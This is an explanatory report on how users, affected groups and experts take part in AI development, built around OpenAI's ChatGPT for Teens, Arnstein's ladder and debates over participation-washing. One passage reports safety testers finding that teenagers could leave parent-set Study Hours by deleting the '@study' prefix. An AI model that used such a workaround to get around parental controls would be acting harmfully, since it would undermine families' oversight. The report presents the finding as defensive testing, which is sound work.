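# How users and affected groups take part in AI development and safety review

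## What participation in AI development means

Participation in AI development means that people outside a developer's staff help decide what an AI system should do, how it should behave and whether it is safe enough to release. Most are people who use the system or whose lives it changes. The methods range from a ten-minute survey to a seat on a board. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, a handbook from a non-profit that works with AI companies, lists focus groups, diary studies, community advisory boards and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Many of the ideas come from Scandinavian workplaces of the 1970s, and the best-known criticism of them comes from American city planning in the 1960s.

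### Whom a company might ask

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. According to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), it restricts content about suicide and self-harm, blocks romantic and sexual chats, and guides students to work out homework answers themselves. The mode turns on automatically for anyone who gives an age under 18 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

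A company deciding whom to consult about a half-built AI product, some months before launch, could invite teenagers, parents, psychologists, or a few dozen citizens chosen by lottery.

The teenagers are users, meaning people who operate a system or talk to it directly. They know things nobody else in the room knows, such as what they would type at one in the morning and how they would respond to a homework reminder. This is lived experience, which is knowledge a person gains from being in a situation rather than from studying it professionally.

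Parents can be both users and members of an affected group. A parent who sets "quiet hours" is a user of the parental controls. But much of the chatbot's effect on a family comes from conversations the parent never sees, which also puts parents in an affected group, meaning people whose lives a system changes whether or not they use it. Teachers who mark homework done with the chatbot belong to one too. Parents' views cannot replace their children's. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports a survey in which 76 percent of respondents were less than comfortable with the idea of such chatbots, despite a shortage of therapists. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that, within one week, almost nine in ten of the teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it to learn, look something up, practise a skill or get work done. One figure measures comfort and the other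 measures use, and they concern different products, but a company that asked only parents would get the wrong picture of the teenagers who use its chatbot.

A psychologist is an expert adviser, chosen by the company for professional knowledge. She can identify which signs of distress predict danger across thousands of adolescents, which no single fifteen-year-old can do, but she doesn't know from her own life whether a teenager would stop confiding in the software after learning that it might alert a parent.

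Representatives speak for other people and answer to them through election, membership or an organisation's rules. A teenager whom a company picks from its user base to give an opinion does not become a representative by taking part. Representatives and individual users tend to raise different issues. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists one representative group's top goals, which include preventing catastrophic risk and letting US states pass their own AI laws, issues that few teenagers testing a study tool would raise first.

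Citizens drawn by lot have no special stake or knowledge. They are useful for weighing one group's interests against another's. With the parental alerts, for example, teenagers have an interest in privacy and parents have an interest in being warned. Psychologists can estimate when a warning helps, but they have no special authority to decide how much privacy a seventeen-year-old should give up for a somewhat better chance of rescue, because that is not a clinical question.

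OpenAI's public account of its consultations is mostly about experts. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts with helping to build Study Mode, the tutoring function, and says that developmental science and expert guidance informed OpenAI's rules for under-18s. The company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has eight members, and *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health) lists their fields as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI also plans to form a council of experts and leaders in fields such as child development, jointly with CodeAI, its partner in AI education.

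OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published twelve days before the launch, mentions youth representatives at a meeting earlier that year and plans to convene teenagers and families. In July OpenAI had said that it works closely with teens and parents, but it did not name anything they had changed. A teen AI council followed on 7 October, seven weeks after the launch, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. This doesn't prove that teenagers had no effect on the product, but it does mean that a reader who sees the word "council" has to check who sits on it.

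### Where outsiders can enter

How much a participant can change depends heavily on when the developer asks.

When developers are choosing which problem to work on, everything is still open, including whether to build anything. Partnership on AI notes that they can use an early market study to find out whether people need an AI product at all. For the chatbot for teenagers, this is when to ask whether it should be a homework tutor, a confidant or both. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) calls this phase "co-framing" and says citizens, specialists and engineers should finish it with a shared definition of the problem, a first register of risks and a plan for later participation.

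Outsiders who contribute data can influence whom the system learns from and what it learns to treat as offensive or dangerous. People in different regions, for instance, label different words as obscene. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which volunteers without formal training helped to produce translation systems and new datasets for more than 30 African languages. But supplying data does not in itself give people a say. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images that researchers used to train and test image recognition. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries filtered and checked the images. Their labour was essential, yet published accounts of such datasets often leave the workers out.

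Many products are past the data stage before anyone thinks of consulting users or affected groups. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, uses a general model rather than a separate one for teenagers. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research body within the children's media group Common Sense Media, describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) and interface features that OpenAI switches on for teenage accounts. Participants could reshape any of these. But Elmqvist and colleagues concede that no community process can overcome the barriers of capital and scale in training the underlying model. They see more room for participation in the systems that developers build on top.

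The next stage is writing the rules for model behaviour. OpenAI keeps its rules in a document called the Model Spec, and added principles for under-18s in December 2025. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). A reviewer at this stage can change what the model is supposed to do, such as when it should point a teenager to a crisis line or whether it may play a romantic character. Engineers still have to make the model follow the rules.

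Safety testing shows where the model fails. Participants can expose faults, and the developer can patch them or tighten a filter, but the product's purpose is usually already settled. Users have an advantage in finding faults because they know the shortcuts people take. The institute's testers found that a teenager could leave parent-set Study Hours by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message. A teenager asked to test the product could plausibly have found this before launch.

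At the launch decision, a developer's remaining options are to release, delay, restrict or cancel the system. Restrictions can include raising the minimum age or holding back one feature. Participants' influence depends on whether they can impose such conditions or only recommend them. Mushkani and colleagues propose that communities have veto rights and share in decisions at checkpoints throughout a system's life. The proposal came out of four workshops in Montréal with twenty participants: nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates. It therefore reflects professionals' views of what citizens should be able to do, and no one has shown that it works in practice.

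Outsiders get the best evidence from monitoring after launch, when real people are using the system. Community panels can track new problems and help judge users' complaints. Developers can repair or withdraw the product, but a repair comes too late for the people the fault has already affected.

In practice these stages loop, because a bad test result can send engineers back to the data or the rules. Even so, participants tend to be brought in late. Partnership on AI warns that user research often starts once a product is largely designed or already in use, and a survey of projects by Delgado and colleagues found that most participation came after the core decisions. Mushkani and colleagues add that experts usually keep control of both defining the problem and governing the system after launch.

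### From Scandinavian unions to Arnstein's ladder

Much participation in AI development draws on participatory design, which grew out of projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s. Employers were bringing computers into skilled work, and workers feared that the machines would replace them or strip the skill out of their jobs. According to Elmqvist and colleagues, the researchers held that workers had a democratic right to shape the tools of their trade, rather than treating the problem as one of user-friendliness. They worked by mutual learning, in which designers studied how people did the job while workers learned what the technology could do. One strand of the movement, the Collective Resource Approach, added bargaining power by spreading knowledge about new systems among workers so that their unions could negotiate over those systems.

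Large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the same period, but with a different aim. Birhane and colleagues describe it as a way to raise quality and cut time and costs by bringing end users into the design process. Customers got somewhat better products, but the people who helped design them did not have to benefit. Both aims persist in AI work, often under the same name, which is one reason a developer and a community group can leave the same workshop with different ideas of its purpose.

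The criticism came from city planning, in Sherry Arnstein's 1969 paper "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Officials were holding meetings and appointing committees, but residents often found that nothing changed. She called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and she ranked arrangements by how much power citizens actually held. The table lists her rungs from the top down, with chatbot examples added for this report.

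| Rung | What happens | A teenage chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | A young people's organisation runs the service and hires the engineers |
| Delegated power | Citizens hold a majority or a veto | A board of teenagers and parents can block the launch |
| Partnership | Citizens and officials share decisions under agreed rules | Company and panel must both approve the rules for model behaviour |
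| Placation | A few citizens get seats, but officials keep the right to decide | Two teenagers join a council whose advice the company may ignore |
| Consultation | Officials ask for views and promise nothing | The company surveys teenagers and parents |
| Informing | Officials tell citizens what will happen | The company publishes a guide to the new safeguards |
| Therapy | Officials treat citizens' complaints as a fault in the citizens | The company answers complaints about overuse with lessons in self-control |
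| Manipulation | Officials use a powerless committee to win support | The company shows off a teen panel at the launch and asks it nothing |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She knew the scheme was crude, because neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and real arrangements don't divide neatly into rungs. The ladder also measures only who holds power, and a panel with a veto may still use it badly. It is still useful for looking past labels. A "teen council" could sit on almost any rung, depending on what it may review, what it may see and what follows from its advice.

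Birhane and colleagues explain that AI research began as a speculative academic and industrial venture and largely missed the earlier waves of participatory work. When developers turned to systems that learn from data, they needed large numbers of non-experts, mainly to label it. After researchers documented harms from machine learning in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring, more people called for a real say in AI development. More also complained of participation-washing, which is using consultation to make a decision look legitimate when the consultation could not have changed it. By 2023 Corbett and colleagues had applied Arnstein's ladder to recent studies of participatory AI. Elmqvist and colleagues report that most of the work they examined informed or consulted people without sharing control with them.

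The Scandinavian model is hard to apply to AI development. A union dealt with one employer over one workplace and could call its members out on strike. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, who live in many countries and have no union.

### Five kinds of outcome

When a developer says that participation "made a difference", it may mean any of five things.

A changed procedure is a new way of making decisions, such as OpenAI setting up a teen council or promising to answer its advice in writing. A changed design is a difference in the product or its written rules, such as a new alert or a stricter rule on role-play. A changed launch decision means the developer delays, restricts or cancels a release it would otherwise have made. Changed model behaviour means the system responds differently when people use it. Changed harm or benefit to people would, in the teen council example,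 mean fewer teenagers in danger or more of them learning algebra.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, as ChatGPT for Teens shows. OpenAI changed the design: it wrote rules against encouraging emotional dependence and announced additional parental notifications about eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, and after the launch it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch the chatbot missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers judged necessary, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating produced no parental alert.

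That is fairly good evidence about behaviour, because the comparison uses the same prompts. It can't fully separate the effect of the teen mode from any other changes OpenAI made in those weeks. It also doesn't measure harm. The accounts belonged to testers, and whether a missed alert leads to a child being injured depends on facts that prompts can't supply. Torney and Radesky named several on launch day in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, including how long a notification takes to reach a parent and how many families link their accounts, which matters because even an alert that works perfectly doesn't help a family that never turned it on.

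A panel that persuades a company to cancel a product may prevent harm without changing any model's responses. A product may also benefit people for reasons unrelated to the participants' involvement. OpenAI reports promising early gains in student performance from tools like Study Mode, which it designed with teachers and learning scientists. If the gains hold up, they show that the tool helps students, but not whether the teachers made it better. The teachers' influence is the difference between what OpenAI decided and what it would have decided without them, so assessing it requires knowing what OpenAI had planned to build before they were involved.

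## Arguments for and against giving affected people a say

Three arguments support giving users and affected groups a say in AI development. Affected people may know about harms that developers miss, they may have a right to share in decisions that govern their lives, and they may accept a decision more readily if they helped to make it. A developer can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental reasons for democratic control, which depend on its consequences, from non-instrumental ones, which hold whatever the consequences. If a cheap automated test found every harm that a panel of benefit claimants would find, a developer who accepted only the argument from knowledge would have no reason to convene the panel, but one who accepted the argument from rights would still have a reason.

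### Do affected people foresee harms?

One argument for giving affected people a say is that they know things about their situation that designers don't. The argument also depends on this knowledge extending to systems nobody has built yet, and on developers being able to collect it in time to act on it.

The starting premise, that people who use or are affected by a system can see problems its developers miss, is the easiest to defend. Sharvari Bondre, in an essay for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes research by Møller and colleagues on job-placement services in Danish municipalities. The data scientists assumed they would build algorithms to profile individual job seekers, but the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation, which a better profile would not fix. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir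 and Chancellor, 2025) cites work by Stapleton and colleagues in which parents' involvement in the design of child-welfare algorithms gave a fuller picture of where the algorithms might fall short.

But these participants already knew the institutions in question, so the examples are better evidence that they can diagnose existing faults than that they can foresee new ones. A parent who has been through an investigation can report how a caseworker misread her file, and can guess that software trained on such files will misread the next one. She will often be right, because new software usually goes into existing institutions and can repeat their faults. Her experience is much less help in predicting faults that come from the software itself, such as a chatbot's safeguards weakening over a long conversation.

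Abstract questions make foresight even harder. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which people reacted differently to an AI system depending on whether they had a realistic task or an abstract substitute. They imagine asking a high-school teacher whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" matters more in a language model. She could say far more about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in her own classroom.

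In a direct test, affected people and engineers would list, before launch, the failures they expect, and researchers would then count which ones happened. The Danish and child-welfare studies did not do this. Affected people plausibly foresee harms in settings they know, but there is little evidence here that they do so for unfamiliar technology.

This argument is also weaker in practice because developers tend to consult the wrong people. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports interviews with 18 "participation brokers", who recruit participants and turn their contributions into something engineers can use. The brokers typically prioritized a system's intended users, such as medical professionals using a diagnostic tool, and often struggled to engage people affected indirectly, such as patients. Yet the developers of such a tool are more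 likely to lack patients' knowledge than doctors'. Most interviewees came from projects with a reputation for good collaboration, so ordinary practice is probably no better.

### Who has a right to a say?

The main premise of the argument from rights is that people have a claim to share in decisions that set the conditions of their lives. If some decisions about AI set those conditions, and the people concerned have no share in them now, then someone owes them a share. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's predictions.

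Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) take the main premise of *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In her account, people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. This can happen even when nobody behaves badly. For example, a benefits office could treat every claimant correctly and still dominate them all if they had no way to influence what its software flags as suspicious.

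The premise that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too broad. A neighbour who sells her house, or an employer who hires another applicant, can change someone's life without owing them a vote. Defenders therefore need to explain why some decisions do require giving affected people a say. The most plausible answers are that the decision is imposed by force, that people can't opt out of it, and that it affects a large part of their lives.

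Software that looks for welfare fraud meets all the conditions for domination. A claimant can't take her claim to another agency, and losing her benefits may leave her unable to pay the rent. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities to show that civil servants often develop such systems at their own discretion, without elected politicians choosing the policy. They concede that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens in the same way, though it could still oppress a group whose views nobody had heard.

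Giving affected people a say is harder when a chatbot has more than a billion users. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing AI system. They want developers to consider "secondary stakeholders", people with an indirect relationship to a system, such as the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI's threat to their jobs. The simplest version of what philosophers call the all-affected principle gives everyone affected an equal say. For this chatbot, each person's share would be less than a billionth, which is too small to protect anyone.

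One option is to give more say to people with more at stake. Meg Young (2025), in *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People*, argues for starting with those a system is most likely to harm, and warns that random samples of the public may dilute their concerns. Simple arithmetic supports her. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a thousand, a random panel of 100 users has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them.

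But someone, usually the developer, then has to decide who is most at risk, often before any harm has appeared. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public-sector AI, calls participation on these terms "arbitrary power dressed as democratic practice". The right to a say therefore seems to require a way for people to put themselves forward, or for an organisation outside the company to do it for them.

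### Is the trust deserved?

According to the argument from legitimacy, people accept and obey decisions more readily after taking part in them, and their acceptance gives those decisions authority they would otherwise lack. The first claim is psychological and the second is ethical.

There is decent evidence that people accept a decision more readily when they had a say in it or think it was made fairly. Elmqvist and colleagues report that Scandinavian workers who had influence over new technology in the 1970s resisted it less. Wielinga and Buijsman review studies from the 1970s onward which found that people are more satisfied with an outcome, even one that goes against them, when they think the process was fair. However, satisfaction is different from obedience, since a claimant who depends on a benefits office for food will follow its rules whatever she thinks of them.

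In a 2019 experiment, Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to divide goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them together and depart from its recommendation, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make them think it was fairer.

Those groups could have altered the algorithm's division, but they looked at the alternatives and kept it. Wielinga and Buijsman allow that participants may simply have realised it was already the best available. Whether the discussion or that realisation persuaded them, their trust had a basis in fact. A company might conclude from this that it can win trust without altering its product. If it set up a panel whose advice it never meant to follow, the members might report the same rise in trust, but they would be mistaken.

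When participation changes nothing, the developer has earned participants' trust if they could find faults and get them fixed but found none, but not if it had already made the decision before asking them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) note in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that designers have turned to participatory methods when they expected the public to resist a product, and that international development agencies used them to overcome local resistance to their schemes. In such cases, greater acceptance can leave people worse off, because resistance may have been their only way to stop a bad scheme.

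### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) accepts that AI needs democratic control but opposes wider and deeper public participation as the way to get it. He argues that the grounds for participation are weak, and that it duplicates existing governance and uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He adds that participation creates moral oversights and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it.

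*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reconstructs Himmelreich's argument that the grounds for participation in AI are weak. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a cooperative system would justify it, but in Himmelreich's view AI itself introduces none of these. For example, a benefits office could cut off a claimant's money before it bought an algorithm, and voters and courts already have ways to control the office.

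Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce, because people can't opt out of it once medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. But the same argument applies to electricity and accounting standards, and few people conclude that every affected group needs a seat on the board that sets accounting standards. Wielinga and Buijsman argue more convincingly that social networks and search engines could not have their reach without algorithms, so their effects can't all be attributed to older institutions. Their Dutch example also weakens the charge of duplication, since elected politicians existed but often did not make the decision.

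Himmelreich could answer that this is a fault in the administration and should be fixed there. He proposes making administrative and executive bodies more democratic instead of adding participants. This is a serious alternative for a city's welfare office. It helps less with a chatbot company whose users live under many governments, although each of those governments can still regulate the company. A company panel doesn't fill this gap either. Birhane and colleagues favour participation, but they agree with Himmelreich to the extent that they think activities convened by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

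His objection about resources is harder to dismiss. The most marginalised people, he writes, lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to organise effectively, so participation tends to favour those who already have influence. *Participatory AI & Social Justice* (Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes how participation demands a lot of time, money and emotional labour from both researchers and participants.

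Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which would ease the financial burden of taking part. They acknowledge that some people on unemployment benefits are too unwell to work and so couldn't take part even if paid. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that governments scale participation to the risk and compare its cost with the cost of a harmful system. That comparison favours participation only if the participants would have prevented the harm, so this reply depends on the argument from knowledge.

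The same paper also addresses the objection that citizens lack expertise. It proposes that residents set a system's objectives, its constraints and the risks they will accept, while experts work out the technical details within those limits. This division of labour is sensible, but residents sometimes need technical information to do their part. For example, a limit on how many innocent people a fraud detector may flag is a moral choice, but a panel can't make it well without learning how many guilty people the detector would miss under a stricter limit.

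The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Himmelreich favours public deliberation about AI, and Maas and Moreno Inglés want representatives of affected groups, rather than everyone, to take part. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

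### Participation-washing, unpaid work and co-optation

Other critics accept the case for participation but doubt that much of what companies and public bodies offer is real participation. Sloane and colleagues warn that participation-washing can become routine. For example, when a city requires workshops for planning approval, the planners may hold one to get the permit and use nothing from it in the plan.

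Sloane and colleagues also count much unpaid labour as participation. People who classify photographs to prove that they are human, or whose phones supply Google Maps with traffic data, improve machine-learning products, often without noticing. Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, hold that people must know they are participating for it to count as participation. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask these people for consent, let them opt out and pay those who agree. That is reasonable, but it concerns fair treatment more than a say, since paying a driver for her traffic data would give her no more control over the map.

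The complaint about unpaid work does apply to panels. A claimant who spends six evenings explaining why a city's software makes mistakes about people like her is doing work that a consultant would charge for. Wielinga and Buijsman, borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Pohlhaus, liken this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible.

Participation is co-opted when others take the benefit of what participants achieve. Volunteers in Masakhane, a grassroots network, build machine translation for African languages. Birhane and colleagues point out that companies with more data and computing power could use the results to improve their own products and return little to the speakers. They also see a precedent in British colonial Africa in the 1920s, where administrators ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' participation to claim legitimacy.

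In 2018, participants in a Māori project in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech-recognition tools. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, and insisted that any technology built on them must directly and primarily benefit Māori people. Birhane and colleagues count such collective refusal as a form of participation. The refusal worked because the community held something that companies wanted. A teenager on a company's advisory council can usually withhold only the use of her name, though a company seeking legitimacy may value that highly.

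### Can participation scale?

Participatory methods began in single workplaces and neighbourhoods, and they do not fit well with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. Suresh and colleagues reviewed attempts to involve the public in these models and found what they call a "participatory ceiling". People could rank a model's answers, vote on principles for it or search it for faults, but the developer decided what to do with the results.

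In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. The developers kept the statements that drew wide agreement and dropped more controversial ones, such as those about whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. This made it easier to write a coherent set of rules, but it also left the developers to decide the controversial questions, where it matters most who decides.

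Suresh and colleagues give two reasons why participation is limited. Companies have little incentive to share control, and a model meant for everyone can't draw on local knowledge. New laws or new owners could change the incentives, but a general-purpose model would still not be built for a particular setting, even if it were publicly owned.

They propose moving much of the participation to the places where people use the model. Their example is a hypothetical tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient organisations would pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared speech model, and check the model for known risks, so that each clinic would not have to repeat the same tests. Each clinic's patients and staff would then decide whether they wanted the tool in the examination room.

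Others dispute that scale is a fixed obstacle. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) argues that commercial AI spread only because companies invested in the infrastructure for it, and that participation could spread too with comparable investment. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) questions whether participation needs to scale. It reviews ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways of gathering public input, and finds a largely unspoken assumption that participation must be scalable. It recommends other forms of participation, perhaps outside technology companies.

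Local participation answers much of the objection, but some decisions arise only for the general model, such as what data to train it on, which dangerous abilities to remove and whether to release it. Patients who can refuse a transcription tool at their clinic still can't stop a stranger from using the same underlying model to commit fraud. For these decisions, representation looks more promising than consulting a billion people. Suresh and colleagues suggest a similar approach for journalists, who individually have little leverage over AI companies that train on their work. A union such as the NewsGuild could negotiate licences for all its members, much as Scandinavian unions once bargained over office computers.

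### Two panels with the same advice

Two hypothetical cities, Northtown and Southtown, plan to use the same software to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Each convenes a panel of twelve claimants. Both panels see the same documents and advise their city to launch the software, but to remove postcodes from its inputs and telephone people before suspending their payments. Both cities follow the advice. The only difference is that Northtown's panel could have stopped the launch, while Southtown had committed to launching before its panel met.

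Claimants in the two cities are now treated the same. If participation matters only for the knowledge it supplies, the two panels were equally good. They also had the same influence on the design, because without its panel each city would have kept the postcodes and skipped the telephone calls.

The argument from rights distinguishes the two panels, because Northtown's claimants had power over the officials who had power over them, while Southtown's could only improve a system they were going to get anyway. Maas and Moreno Inglés hold that real control requires being able to refuse a system in the first place. To claim legitimacy, Northtown can also say that a panel of claimants let the launch go ahead, while Southtown can say only that its panel preferred this version to a worse one.

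A panel's power to refuse can matter even if the panel never uses it. Officials who know a panel can refuse are likely to bring it a better proposal. Real panels with and without this power would also rarely give identical advice. Southtown's members couldn't prevent the launch, so they had good reason not to spend their evenings opposing it, and their silence is weak evidence of whether they wanted it.

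*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that participants seldom get to make the key design decisions, so Southtown's arrangement is probably the more common one. Bondre explains that even well-run processes struggle to conclude "don't build this" because funding, careers and timetables all depend on delivering a piece of technology. Participants without formal power can still say it, as a welfare panel in Amsterdam did when it advised the city to stop, but somebody else has to be willing to act on the advice.

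Giving every panel a veto would create new problems. A panel of twelve claimants might block software that would pay other claimants faster. *The urban right to AI* also acknowledges that organised interests can capture participatory bodies. Northtown could address this worry by leaving the final decision to its elected council, which answers to all the city's voters, including claimants. The council would need to hear the panel before committing to the software and remain free to cancel it. An AI company has no equivalent of the council, so it would have to give a panel the veto or accept an outside regulator's decision.

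Southtown's process still counts as participation in designing the software, but not in deciding whether to use it. If the city cites the panel as proof that claimants agreed to the launch, that is participation-washing, even if the panel's advice was good.

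## The forms participation takes and how often they are used

A panel of claimants that reviews one system before launch, as in Northtown and Southtown, is one way to involve people in AI development. The table lists nine ways, with the typical length and timing of each.

| Form | Who takes part | How long it lasts and when it meets | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert council | Professionals, such as psychologists | Years, with regular meetings | Professional advice on products and policies |
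| User council | Users or their chosen representatives | Years, with regular meetings | Advice based on using the product |
| Youth or parent council | Teenagers or parents | A year or more, until members age out or leave | Advice and sometimes public statements |
| Public advisory panel | Members of the public | As long as the project it advises | Comments on a series of decisions |
| Community consultation | People from one defined group | Days or weeks, usually once a plan exists | A summary of the group's views |
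| Deliberative forum | Ordinary people, usually drawn partly by lot | A few days or weekends, before a policy decision | Recommendations with reasons |
| Co-design workshop | Designers and likely users | One or more sessions, while the design is still open | Requirements, sketches and prototypes |
| Pre-release trial | A group of users | Days to months, shortly before launch | Fault reports and data on use |
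| Red teaming by affected people | People whom a failure would hurt | Hours to weeks, before a launch or an update | Examples of harmful behaviour |

### Standing panels and short events

Councils and public advisory panels have named members who meet repeatedly, so the members can find out whether anyone acted on their previous advice. OpenAI has an expert council on well-being and, since October 2026, a teen AI council. The teen council is also a user council for one age group if its members use ChatGPT.

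Youth councils exist outside AI companies too. ConnectSafely's *Youth Open Letter on Online Safety Policy* describes how the online-safety organisation's Youth Advisory Council joined teen councils around the world to appeal to governments, schools and technology companies. Members of an outside council can criticise a product without risking their seats, because the company that makes it didn't appoint them. But they probably don't see the product until its public release.

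A public advisory panel can follow a project from start to finish. *People and Participation*, an overview of the British organisation Connected by Data's work on public involvement, includes a People's Advisory Panel that the organisation ran for Public Voices in AI, a year-long project. Connected by Data has also helped England's Department for Education consult 10- to 18-year-olds about generative AI in education. It developed a toolkit for sessions in schools and youth groups, focusing on what young people want technology companies to consider. Such consultations can reach many more people than a panel, but participants may never learn whether or how their answers were used.

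Deliberative forums spend longer on a single subject. In early 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends learning about AI and discussing its future in Europe, as part of Belgium's presidency of the European Union. The newer Citizens' Track on AI is intended to link public deliberation to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Technology companies have tried forums of very different sizes. *Going public* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, mentions a citizens' jury of fewer than 30 people that Google DeepMind ran with the Royal Society of Arts in 2019. It also mentions a 2022 poll by Meta and Stanford University in which several thousand people from over 30 countries discussed bullying and harassment.

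In co-design workshops, participants help design the product. In a 2017 project on social robots, Lee and colleagues interviewed participants, brainstormed designs with them and then checked the final ideas with the community. Workshops can also show designers what not to build. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project called Wikinsert in which participants rejected automation, which saved the designers from developing features nobody wanted.

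In a pre-release trial, users try a nearly finished product and the developer observes the results. Estonia's national rollout of ChatGPT in schools has a similar purpose on a much larger scale. OpenAI is working with Stanford and Estonian researchers to study its effects and make its use safer. Pupils can influence how schools use ChatGPT and how OpenAI revises it, but they had no say in whether OpenAI released it, because the underlying product was already on the market.

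In red teaming, affected people try to make a system fail in ways that would hurt people like them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens came close to this, but the institute's testers typed the prompts. Teenagers could have used their own slang and asked the questions they really ask, which adult testers have to guess.

### Psychologists advising on teenagers, and teenagers

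A company with one council of eight psychologists and another of eight teenagers could say that both help it understand young people. Suppose it shows both councils a draft of the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. This is close to a real case, since Becker's Behavioral Health reports that OpenAI's expert council gave feedback on the wording of such notifications.

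Weinberger (2025) points out in *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice* that a system meant to warn parents about intrusive thoughts could accidentally reveal a teenager's sexual orientation or gender identity. Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they mistrust the adults around them. Psychologists can suggest wording that might stop a frightened parent from making things worse, and teenagers can say what would happen in their own homes.

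An experienced clinician would also know this from her patients and could raise the same objection, so the two councils' knowledge overlaps. But a clinician sees only the young people who reach a clinic, and those who hide everything from adults are the least likely to get there.

The teenagers have blind spots too, since those who have never been in danger may value privacy more than those who have. To learn what each council adds, a company could show both the same draft separately and compare their objections.

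Many developers use stand-ins for the intended users. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* describes an education project in which teachers played children to help design a robot's behaviour, and a health-counselling project that used actors as patients. One interviewee recruited colleagues whose backgrounds resembled those of the intended users, but admitted that employees of a technology company might be "strange in different ways". Stand-ins are cheap and can catch obvious mistakes. But a teacher playing a child can only draw on what she has seen children do, so she can't show designers what children hide from teachers.

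OpenAI also consulted experts on a second parental alert, which tells parents that OpenAI has deactivated their teenager's account over violent threats. The only adviser it named for this work was Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence.

OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, published in June 2026, sets out nine principles for protecting young users, none of which requires a company to consult young people. The principles include independent audits and yearly risk assessments based on young people's stage of development, evidence from actual use, and relevant research or regulatory guidance.

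### What young people have asked for

Weinberger, an autistic AI policy researcher studying at Queen's University, argued for standing youth and neurodivergent councils in September 2025. Neurodivergent people, including autistic people, have minds that work differently from most. Weinberger wants AI companies to pay and train the members, brief them before major launches and give them a direct channel to the model's providers.

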